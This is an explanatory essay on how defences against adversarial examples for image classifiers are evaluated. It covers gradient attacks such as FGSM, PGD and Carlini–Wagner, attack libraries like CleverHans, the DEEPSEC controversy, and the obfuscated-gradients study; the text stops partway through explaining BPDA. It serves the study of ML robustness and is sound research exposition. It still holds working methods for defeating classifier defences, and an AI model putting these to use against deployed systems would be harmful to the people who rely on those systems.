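# Shared attack libraries and custom attacks in the evaluation of adversarial defences

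## How a defence is tested by attacking it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph by adding a pattern about as faint as the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. Malware detectors, spam filters and speech recognisers have the same weakness.

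Researchers have proposed many defences, which change how a model is trained, clean its inputs or rebuild its layers to reduce or eliminate the adversarial examples an attacker can find. They test a defence by attacking it and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This count depends on the attack as much as on the model. Evaluators can use ready-made attacks from shared software, which makes results comparable, or write an attack for a specific defence, which takes longer but sometimes finds failures that the ready-made attacks miss.

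### What the attacker may do

A threat model defines the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, perhaps the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

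For images, the limit on an attacker's capabilities is usually a distance. Let x be the original image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel, and let x′ be the altered image. The threat model allows x′ only if its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm measures that distance as the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm measures it as the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Common budgets for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses these values in its public ranking of defended models.

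The two budgets permit quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If an attacker moves every one of them by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can instead move a single number by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and ε. ε must also be small enough that the correct label stays correct. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could do better than guess.

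Real attackers do not measure their changes in norms, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based threat models fit real threats poorly. They justify using these threat models by arguing that a model which fails under such a narrow one will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defence, including the weights (the numbers set by training). A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Other attackers have knowledge between these extremes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at test time, and query access. At a minimum, it assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and may send queries. Carlini and colleagues discuss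 only white-box tests, because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system may keep a replaceable key secret but its security should not depend on hiding how it works.

### Following the gradient

Most white-box attacks reuse the computations that train the model. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model predicts the most probable class. A loss function then measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

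This computation from input to loss is the forward pass. The backward pass runs from the loss back through the layers and computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each number in the network would change the loss. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, continues the backward pass to the input, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

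The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Only the sign of each gradient entry counts, so every number in the image moves up or down by exactly ε. These small changes can have a large effect because they add up across inputs. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96 times m, although no input has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size achieves far less because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

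The gradient, though, describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it, and a full step of ε may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train and to test their models, takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
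2. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α that raises the loss. Under ℓ∞ this means adding α times the sign of the gradient.
4. Project: bring the result back into the allowed region.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))). Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so that it must stay between 92 and 108. If a random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive in the first two rounds, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108. It stays at 108 until the gradient changes sign. Under ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever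 its length exceeds ε. Under both norms, the results must also be valid pixel values. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass, and an attack's query budget is the total number of passes it may use.

An attack with more steps can reduce a model's accuracy further. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attacks with the same perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% for twenty steps.

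FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks: they take ε as given and look for the highest loss within it. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error. The best known come from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who minimise

‖x′ − x‖ + c · f(x′)

where f is zero or less exactly when the attack has reached its goal. In the version that worked best, f compares logits: it measures how far the target class trails the highest-scoring other class. The constant c sets the balance. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original image and fails; if c is too large, it succeeds with a needlessly big change. Carlini and Wagner find a value near the smallest that works by binary search, with a fresh run of gradient descent for each candidate.

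A fixed-budget attack shows whether it can fool the model on each image within a set budget ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives the size of the smallest change it found that fools the model. One run of a minimum-norm attack therefore gives results for every ε. If it needs changes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on four images, for example, it fools the model on two of them at ε = 0.5. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the evaluator has to run the attack again for each new budget.

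### An upper bound and nothing more

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run attacks and report the share of inputs on which the attacks fail. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but an attack can fail either because the model is robust there or because the search missed a counterexample. Evaluators count the input as correctly classified in both cases, so the reported figure can be higher than the true robust accuracy but never lower.

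Two models with the same reported robust accuracy can differ greatly in true robust accuracy, because the reported figure also depends on how good the attack was. If two papers each report 60%, the true figure may be 59% for a model that faced an excellent attack and zero for one that faced a poor attack.

Defensive distillation is a case of the second sort. This defence trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded on every image. Training can also unintentionally make a network appear robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks fitted those examples and had no robustness to PGD. An evaluator using only FGSM would have reported a success. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the general point in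 *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that an attack is a tractable stand-in for the true worst case, and a model can end up optimised for the stand-in. One common way this happens is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients give the attacker no useful direction.

A proof can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated a network into linear and integer constraints and used a solver to determine, for each image, whether any allowed change leads to an error. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest safe. Its robust accuracy is therefore 95.62%, a figure that does not depend on the attacker's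 skill. Across the models they tested, the solver also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that attacks can come close to a proven bound. They reduced another MNIST model's accuracy to 93.96%, against a proven lower bound of 93.32%. For most defences, however, the upper bound from attacks is the useful number, because exact methods do not scale to large networks and certificates that take less computation often fall far below the true robust accuracy, especially when the network was not trained for certification.

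### Adding up several attacks

Any single attack may miss, so evaluators run several and must combine the results. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, attack B on images 4 to 7, and attack C on none. The model's robust accuracy is 60% under A, 60% under B and 100% under C.

| Way of counting | Robust accuracy | The attacker it describes |
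|---|---|---|
| Average over the attacks | 73% | draws one attack at random |
| Best single attack | 60% | settles on one attack for all images |
| Image lost if any attack succeeds | 30% | tries all three on each image |

Only the last row describes an attacker who can choose among the attacks. A white-box attacker always can, since trying all three and keeping whatever works takes only computing time. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected to averaging because security depends on the worst case and attackers don't pick methods at random. The average would also be 60% without attack C, so adding a useless attack makes the defence look thirteen points better. Under the per-image count, an extra attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

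Real attacks overlap more than A and B do. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on one CIFAR-10 model, which still classified 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of images correctly under the respective attacks. Counted image by image, 29.35% were classified correctly under all four, while the average of the four figures is 47%. The best single attack came within two points of the combined result. Carlini and colleagues report that this gap is often small in practice, but they still recommend the per-image count.

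### Libraries, suites, rankings, and attacks made to fit

An attack library is a software package of ready-made attacks with a common interface. Well-known examples are CleverHans, Foolbox and ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox). In the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), FGSM is a single function call with ε as a setting. The user of a library decides which attacks to run, what settings to use, and how to combine the results. An attack suite, such as AutoAttack, runs a fixed set of attacks with fixed settings as one test, so the user does not have to make these decisions.

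Other tools rank defences or attacks. A leaderboard of defences, such as RobustBench, compares models using the same test. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks instead, running many of them against the same models under the same query budget and ranking them by how small a change to the input each one needs.

All of these can be used in an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Suppose a defence passes each image through a smoothing filter before the classifier sees it. If an evaluator runs library PGD on the classifier alone and then filters the resulting images, the attack is not adaptive, and the filter may well remove the perturbation. If the evaluator instead joins the filter and classifier into one model and runs the same library PGD on that, the attack is adaptive, even though it contains no new attack code. The backward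 pass now runs through the filter, so the search finds changes that survive it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends attacking the full defence in this way wherever gradients can pass through it.

A custom attack is an adaptive attack that needs code beyond a library's built-in attacks and options. If a defence uses a filter that rounds its outputs, the backward pass returns zeros, and the evaluator has to supply a differentiable stand-in (a technique called BPDA). If the filter is random, the evaluator has to average gradients over many draws (EOT). A defence that rejects suspicious inputs may require a new loss that rewards the attack for passing the detector as well as for misleading the classifier. Whether an attack counts as custom depends on the library and its version, since a later release may include an option for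 what once needed custom code.

Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks because researchers tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, against earlier defences. But it is easy to write a custom attack that would not work on any model, so they advise trying a new attack first on a model already known to be breakable.

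## CleverHans and DEEPSEC: what shared code makes comparable

It is easy to implement a known attack badly. If a research group codes its own FGSM and reports that a model keeps 90% accuracy under it, a reader cannot tell whether the model is robust or the code is faulty. Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and others wrote CleverHans, an open-source library first described in 2016, to rule out faulty code by giving everyone the same attack implementations.

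A misprint in their *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* is also a good argument for standardising on code rather than on formulas. The report gives FGSM as the image plus ε times the gradient, omitting the sign function that Goodfellow and colleagues apply to the gradient. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.001 and ε is 0.3, FGSM moves the pixel by 0.3, but the printed formula moves it by only 0.0003. An attack coded from that formula would make many models wrongly appear robust.

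### One interface for every attack

CleverHans separates attack code from model code. Most attacks in the library are objects whose generate() function takes inputs and returns altered versions of them. A model can be anything that meets a short specification, and the library includes a wrapper for simple models built in Keras, a neural-network toolkit. Once researchers have wrapped their model, they can run different attacks on it without rewriting the model or the attacks.

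Version 2.1.0 has eleven attacks. Besides FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, they include the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start, and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few pixels a lot instead of many pixels a little. JSMA computes how each input number affects each class score. If raising a number would lower the target class's score, or would raise the other classes' scores taken together, that number gets a saliency of zero. Otherwise its saliency is the product of the two effects: a number that raises the target score at a rate of 0.4 and lowers the others at a combined rate of 0.3 gets 0.12. The attack changes the number with the highest saliency and repeats until the model predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. (In practice it picks numbers in pairs.)

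One of the eleven, SPSA, estimates the model's gradients instead of computing them, by moving the input slightly in random directions and measuring how the loss changes. Papernot and colleagues recommend it for models that are not differentiable or whose gradients point in useless directions.

Two groups can call the same function through a shared interface and run attacks of very different strength, because users still choose the settings. The Carlini–Wagner attack has five main ones: the margin by which the wrong class must win, the learning rate, the number of binary-search steps, the number of iterations per step, and the starting value of c.

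### What to report, and when a bug fix breaks a comparison

For this reason Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library's version, the attacks they used and the value of every parameter they set. Researchers must also describe their test data and preprocessing, because the library supplies neither. Preprocessing can change an attack's strength even when the function call is identical. If one paper scales pixels from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.3 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its range in the first paper and 15% in the second.

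The versioning rule is more unusual. Version numbers have three parts, as in 2.1.0. Ordinarily, the last part goes up for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature that leaves old code working, and the first part for a change that breaks old code. Papernot and colleagues also require the first part to go up when a change, even a bug fix, alters the accuracy measured in a benchmark. They regard the library as an interface between the description of an experiment and the resulting accuracy, so a fix that changes the accuracy changes the interface.

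Suppose version 2.1.0 clips pixels wrongly in one attack, and a model that scores 70% against that attack scores 62% once the code is corrected. The corrected library must then be version 3.0.0, even if no user has to change any code. If the fix had only corrected an error message, 2.1.1 would have been enough. Readers can therefore tell from the version numbers alone that they should not compare a result from version 2 with one from version 3.

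The instructions are to use the same version as the earlier paper when comparing with a published result, in case some change between versions has escaped notice, and the newest version for a result that stands alone. Matching the earlier version can preserve a known bug. If the old attack was too weak, both the old and new defences will look more robust than they are, perhaps by different amounts. Anyone who wants both a fair comparison and a current estimate has to test the new defence with both versions, and preferably retest the older defence with the newer one.

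### The promise of a robust model

These rules do not ensure that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model", although Papernot and colleagues tell researchers they can be assured of this. Their example of good reporting gives the version of CleverHans, names FGSM as the attack, sets ε to 0.3 and reports a test accuracy of 97.9%. But FGSM takes a single step, and Mądry and colleagues had already trained networks that fitted FGSM examples and had no robustness to PGD. A worthless defence could therefore reach 97.9% even if the code had no errors.

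Choosing a stronger attack from the library is not always enough either. Even a correct implementation of PGD fails on a model with misleading gradients. Papernot and colleagues included SPSA with such models in mind, but users will choose it only if they already suspect that the gradients are misleading.

If two models face the same version of the library's attack, with the same settings and data, and one keeps 60% accuracy while the other keeps 50%, the difference doesn't come from how each group coded the attack. It may still come from the attack suiting one model better than the other.

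Implementations of the same attack can differ. In *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation?*, a discussion on the CleverHans issue tracker, one user could not find a step that Mądry's group includes in its own software, which scales the gradient to a fixed length before each move. Another replied that strict projected gradient descent has no such step and that, for ℓ2 attacks, choosing a different step size for each image could have the same effect. Most evaluators, however, use one step size for all images. With a gradient of length 0.001, a step size of 0.1 and 40 steps, the unscaled attack can move an image at most about 0.004 if the gradient stays that small, which is less than a hundredth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The scaled attack can reach the edge of the budget in five steps. The two users left the question to the library's maintainers.

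### Other libraries, and how long they last

CleverHans 2.1.0 ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, so researchers using PyTorch had to convert their models or recode the attacks. Later releases also support PyTorch, and other libraries have made this work less necessary. Foolbox runs one set of attacks on models from several frameworks and includes many minimum-norm attacks and attacks that need only the model's predictions. ART has the widest scope, as it also covers models other than neural networks and attacks that tamper with training data or copy a model using its outputs. Torchattacks is a compact collection for PyTorch alone. AdvLib, also for PyTorch, emphasises recently published minimum-norm attacks.

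A wide choice of attacks is of little use if some do not work as intended. A Torchattacks user reported that its Carlini–Wagner attack, set to target the least likely class, had a success rate of 0, while BIM scored above 90 in the same situation. The report is listed on Ecosyste.ms, an open-source index, under *Harry24k/adversarial-attacks-pytorch issues and pull requests*. The cause may be a bad setting rather than a bug, but in either case an evaluation that used only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have made the model look perfectly robust.

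A library's code also stays available long after its developers have stopped working on it. The newest conversation on *cleverhans dev*, the mailing list that Papernot and colleagues named as the developers' main channel, dates from August 2019. The developers may have moved their discussions to GitHub, so an inactive list does not prove that the project was abandoned. Someone choosing a library in late 2026 learns more by checking whether its latest release runs on a current version of PyTorch or JAX, and whether the maintainers answer reports that an attack gives wrong results.

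### DEEPSEC: attacks made once and replayed

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) aimed to do more than build a library. They implemented 16 attacks and 13 defences in PyTorch, tested them against each other on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Even Nicholas Carlini, who became the platform's harshest critic, wrote in an early draft of his critique that such an analysis would serve researchers well, since it could help them decide which attacks to try.

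The platform works in four steps:

1. Train ordinary, undefended models and pick a random set of clean test images.
2. Run every attack on the undefended models and save the resulting adversarial examples.
3. Build the defended models.
4. Feed the saved examples to the defended models and count the errors.

Generating the saved examples takes only 16 attack runs per dataset, because no attack is run on the defended models. Running each of the 16 attacks afresh on each of the 13 defences would take 16 × 13 = 208 runs.

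Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which researchers call transfer. Replaying saved examples measures how well a defence resists transfer, but a defence can resist it completely and still be fragile. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.55, and an attack can change a pixel by at most 0.1. The undefended model classifies the image as "cat" whenever the first pixel is above 0.5, and the defended model does so whenever the second is. An attack on the undefended model lowers the first pixel to 0.45 and leaves the second unchanged, because it has no effect on that model's loss. The defended model still classifies the saved image as "cat", so it appears perfectly robust. An attack on the defended model would lower the second pixel to 0.45 and succeed just as easily.

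In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), an issue he opened on DEEPSEC's GitHub page, Carlini used the analogy of a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would crash on it, but no one should call the machine more secure, because its designer has only broken the existing exploits. His finished critique, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), classed the whole evaluation as non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query and transfer-only, whereas Ling and colleagues had called it non-adaptive and white-box.

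The owner of the DEEPSEC repository, ryderling, replied in the same discussion. The paper did state at the start of its second section that it assumes an attacker who knows the target model fully but does not know about any defence. That is a coherent threat model, and it explains the paper's use of "white-box", which refers to the undefended model. He also argued that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge and skill, and that nobody can prove that a given adaptive attack is the best one. He added that users could attack most of the defences directly by replacing the undefended model's file with the defended model's.

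His point about skill is correct, and it is a real difficulty for anyone comparing many defences by one procedure, but it does not justify replaying examples. A third option, between replaying examples and tailoring an attack to each defence, is to run the same unmodified PGD on every defended model. This takes no special skill, treats all the defences the same way, and is the minimum for a white-box test according to Carlini's critique. If most of the defences required only swapping a file, Ling and colleagues could have reported those results themselves.

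Carlini's answer was mostly about wording. He was willing to set aside the disagreement over security evaluation if the paper's general statements also included the restriction, with "defending against some adversarial attacks" changed to "defending against transfer-only attacks". He wanted the change because, even before the conference, a speaker at another security meeting had quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

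### What the averages describe

DEEPSEC summarised each defence by its mean accuracy over all the attacks, which belonged to different threat models. Some are ℓ∞ attacks, some are ℓ2 attacks, and JSMA limits how many input values change (ℓ0). Carlini worked out that a score of 60% then means that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a threat model at random (ℓ∞ with a probability of 50%, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%) and then a random attack of that kind. Because the average is unweighted, these probabilities are each threat model's share of the attacks in the table.

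The averages also affected the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a simple form of adversarial training had the highest average, above the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues, although it had been weaker than that training against direct attacks under every measure of distortion.

In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), ryderling defended the averages as a measure of practical security. He wrote that people reasonably consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither withstands every attack. He also pointed out that Mądry's model is robust only within the budget it was trained for, so its accuracy within that budget is not an absolute worst case.

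Carlini agreed that security comes in degrees but replied that accuracy under the worst attack already measures them. Mądry's model kept roughly 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, against 9% for PixelDefend, which cleans images before classifying them. The Windows comparison also depends on how often real attackers use each attack. An average over attacks could estimate practical security if it weighted them by that frequency, but DEEPSEC's weights reflected only which attacks the platform contained.

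The remark about budgets is stronger, but it also counts against DEEPSEC's own tests. Ling and colleagues tested ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual value, and ran ℓ0 attacks on defences that claimed only ℓ∞ robustness. Results outside a defence's stated limits can be useful to a buyer, but a paper has to label them as such and should not average them with results inside those limits.

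### The same attacks, coded again

DEEPSEC's interface was as uniform as CleverHans's, but Ling and colleagues had written new code to implement it. Its attacks succeeded much less often than they should have on MNIST, with ε = 0.3 for the ℓ∞ attacks and JSMA limited to changing 10% of the pixels.

| Attack | Success in DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
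| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's re-implementation, same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans, same model |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier work by Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier work by Mądry and colleagues |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence because each uses the same model and changes only the attack code. In the other two, differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

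Carlini's draft describes how he compared DEEPSEC's FGSM with CleverHans's across frameworks. He copied the weights of DEEPSEC's PyTorch model into a TensorFlow model and checked that the two gave the same prediction, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. He then ran CleverHans's FGSM on the copy, which misclassified 61% of the altered images. The original PyTorch model also misclassified 61% of those images, which rules out an error in the copying. He could not identify at the time what was wrong with DEEPSEC's version.

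Chance cannot explain the gap either. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. His own 66% is almost five standard deviations above that mean. The spread is odd, because FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it has no random step and should return the same result every time on a fixed model and fixed images. It also makes the rest of DEEPSEC's table less reliable, since the table gave single figures without error bars. If two attacks each have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or about 9.6 points, so a lead of less than about 19 points (two standard deviations) could be luck.

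Some settings also could not be determined. For one variant of FGSM, the paper gave an ε of 0.05 while the code's instructions gave 0.1, according to the draft. The paper did not state the number of iterations for any of the gradient-based attacks. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the code used five binary-search steps instead of the original ten. The paper did not mention this change, though Carlini thought it made little difference. A published set of parameters in the style of CleverHans would have exposed all of these discrepancies.

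### A success rate from 134 images

DEEPSEC also had a fault in how it counted results, which no attack library controls. It tested the defended models only on adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended model, so each attack had a different set of test images, and weak attacks had fewer of them.

Carlini's example is a pair of attacks that push an image towards the class the model considers least likely, LLC in a single step and ILLC in many. Their success rates on the model with PGD-based training count only images that had already fooled the undefended model. LLC's rate was 39% of 134 images, or about 52, while ILLC's was 16.3% of 1,000 images, or 163. LLC therefore had more than twice the success rate but fooled the defended model with about a third as many images. LLC also started with 1,000 images, but nobody tested the 866 that had failed against the undefended model on the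 defended one. Unless many of those would have fooled the defended model, ILLC is the stronger attack by a wide margin.

In one MNIST test in the tables, attackers succeeded less often with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2. This pattern should have prompted a search for mistakes before publication, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so a competent attacker can never do worse with it. In his draft, Carlini attributes such a result to FGSM, whose single full step can overshoot.

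### The defence has an implementation too

Reimplementing defences for a shared platform can weaken them too. In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), Carlini identified three ways in which DEEPSEC's version of PGD-based training departed from Mądry and colleagues' recipe. It mixed clean images into the training loss, where the recipe uses only adversarial examples. It used a small network, although Mądry and colleagues had argued that robust models need a larger one. It also trained for 20 passes through the MNIST data instead of 83.

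On the first of these, ryderling conceded at once that the authors had mixed the images "carelessly" and said they would correct the code. He doubted that this had hurt the model, since a clean image lies within the allowed region anyway and would act as harmless extra data. Mądry disagreed, saying his group had found that such mixtures made models less robust overall. The mistake is easy to make. CleverHans 2.1.0 has a built-in routine for adversarial training, and Papernot and colleagues describe its loss as the average of the losses on clean and adversarial inputs, which matches an older form of the method. Someone who fed PGD examples into this routine and called the result Mądry's defence would have made DEEPSEC's mistake while using reference code.

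Ling and colleagues deliberately gave every defence the same architecture and the same number of training passes because they thought it unfair to compare defences built on different models. This has some merit, because if one defence gets a network ten times larger, a reader cannot tell how much of its robustness comes from the method and how much from the size. But equal conditions favour whichever method suits them, and here they removed something that one method's inventors had called essential. Mądry accepted that a fixed architecture and training time can make a valid comparison if the experimenters retune the remaining settings for those conditions, but he objected to drawing broad conclusions from conditions that could cripple one of the competitors. In the same reply, ryderling had proposed a remedy, a second round of experiments in which all the retrained defences share a larger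 network.

The repository received its last recorded update on 21 May 2019, about two months after this exchange, and had 15 open issues when Ecosyste.ms refreshed its *DEEPSEC* entry in August 2024.

### If DEEPSEC had used CleverHans

Carlini criticised Ling and colleagues for not comparing their code with the implementations already available in CleverHans. If they had used the CleverHans attacks throughout, FGSM would have succeeded about twice as often and JSMA 95% of the time. Anyone who later used the same version of CleverHans with the same settings could also have compared their results with DEEPSEC's without wondering whether one attack was better coded than the other.

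The other faults would have remained. The platform would still have run correctly made adversarial examples on models they were not made for, averaged the results over three threat models, and compared 134 images with 1,000. PGD-based training would still have used too small a network. A common library standardises how an attack computes its changes, but the evaluator still decides which model to attack, what budget to allow, which images to count and how to combine the results. Two papers that differ on any of these can report different robustness for the same defence while running identical attack code.

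Running each library attack directly on each defended model would have fixed the worst of this, though not for every defence. Carlini noted in his first exchange with ryderling that many of the 13 are not differentiable or mask their gradients, which is why their inventors had believed them secure. Such defences need custom attacks, which libraries can then distribute. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library SecML-Torch, includes an attack adapted from Tramèr and colleagues. It ignores the gradients of one such defence and estimates its own by querying the model at many nearby points. The library's ordinary PGD attack does worse against that defence, and an evaluator has to know this before choosing between the two.

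## Nine defences from 2018 and the gradients that libraries could not compute

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the nine defences in that year's accepted papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors argued for robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that seven of the nine looked robust only because standard attacks could not get a useful gradient out of them. The three researchers wrote custom attacks that circumvented six of these seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

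| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, in part also stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
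| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for the closest one that a generator can produce | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
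| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for an earlier model | None | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

ImageNet is a large dataset of photographs. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. The ℓ2 budgets are perturbation lengths divided by the number of pixels, so 0.005 on a 784-pixel MNIST digit means a length of about 4. Some papers combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. Defense-GAN's 55% on MNIST does not show that it is better than adversarial training, which scored 47% on CIFAR-10, because MNIST is much easier.

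### Missing, random and unusable gradients

Gradient masking can arise by accident during training, as in the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call it obfuscated gradients when the design of the defence causes it, and distinguish three types.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. For example, thermometer encoding with ten levels turns each pixel value into a row of ten entries and sets entry k to 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At 0.70 an entry jumps from 0 to 1, and the gradient does not exist.

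A gradient can also be shattered even when every step is differentiable. LID measures how far an input lies from its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. Its inventors added a penalty for suspicious LID scores to an attack's loss, and this attack never succeeded. The gradient is computed from the distances to the current neighbours, but these change as the input moves, so the direction it gives is soon out of date.

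Defences that make random choices at test time produce stochastic gradients. Random resizing and padding, for example, rescales a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 square. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. A gradient from one forward pass is correct for one of them, and the defence will probably use a different one next time.

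Defences that run a long computation before the classifier can cause vanishing or exploding gradients. PixelDefend uses a generative model, which assigns probabilities to images, to search for the most probable image close to the input. An attacker who differentiates through the whole search must backpropagate through a very deep network, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor per layer. Over 200 layers, a factor of 0.9 per layer shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 200 million times larger.

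### BPDA: a stand-in on the way back

Many of these defences clean an image x with a function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole model is the derivative of g at x times the gradient of f at g(x). An attacker can easily compute the gradient of f, but the derivative of g is zero or missing.

However, the cleaned image has to look like the original, or the classifier would lose accuracy on harmless inputs. So g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can use the derivative of the identity function, which is 1, in place of the derivative of g:

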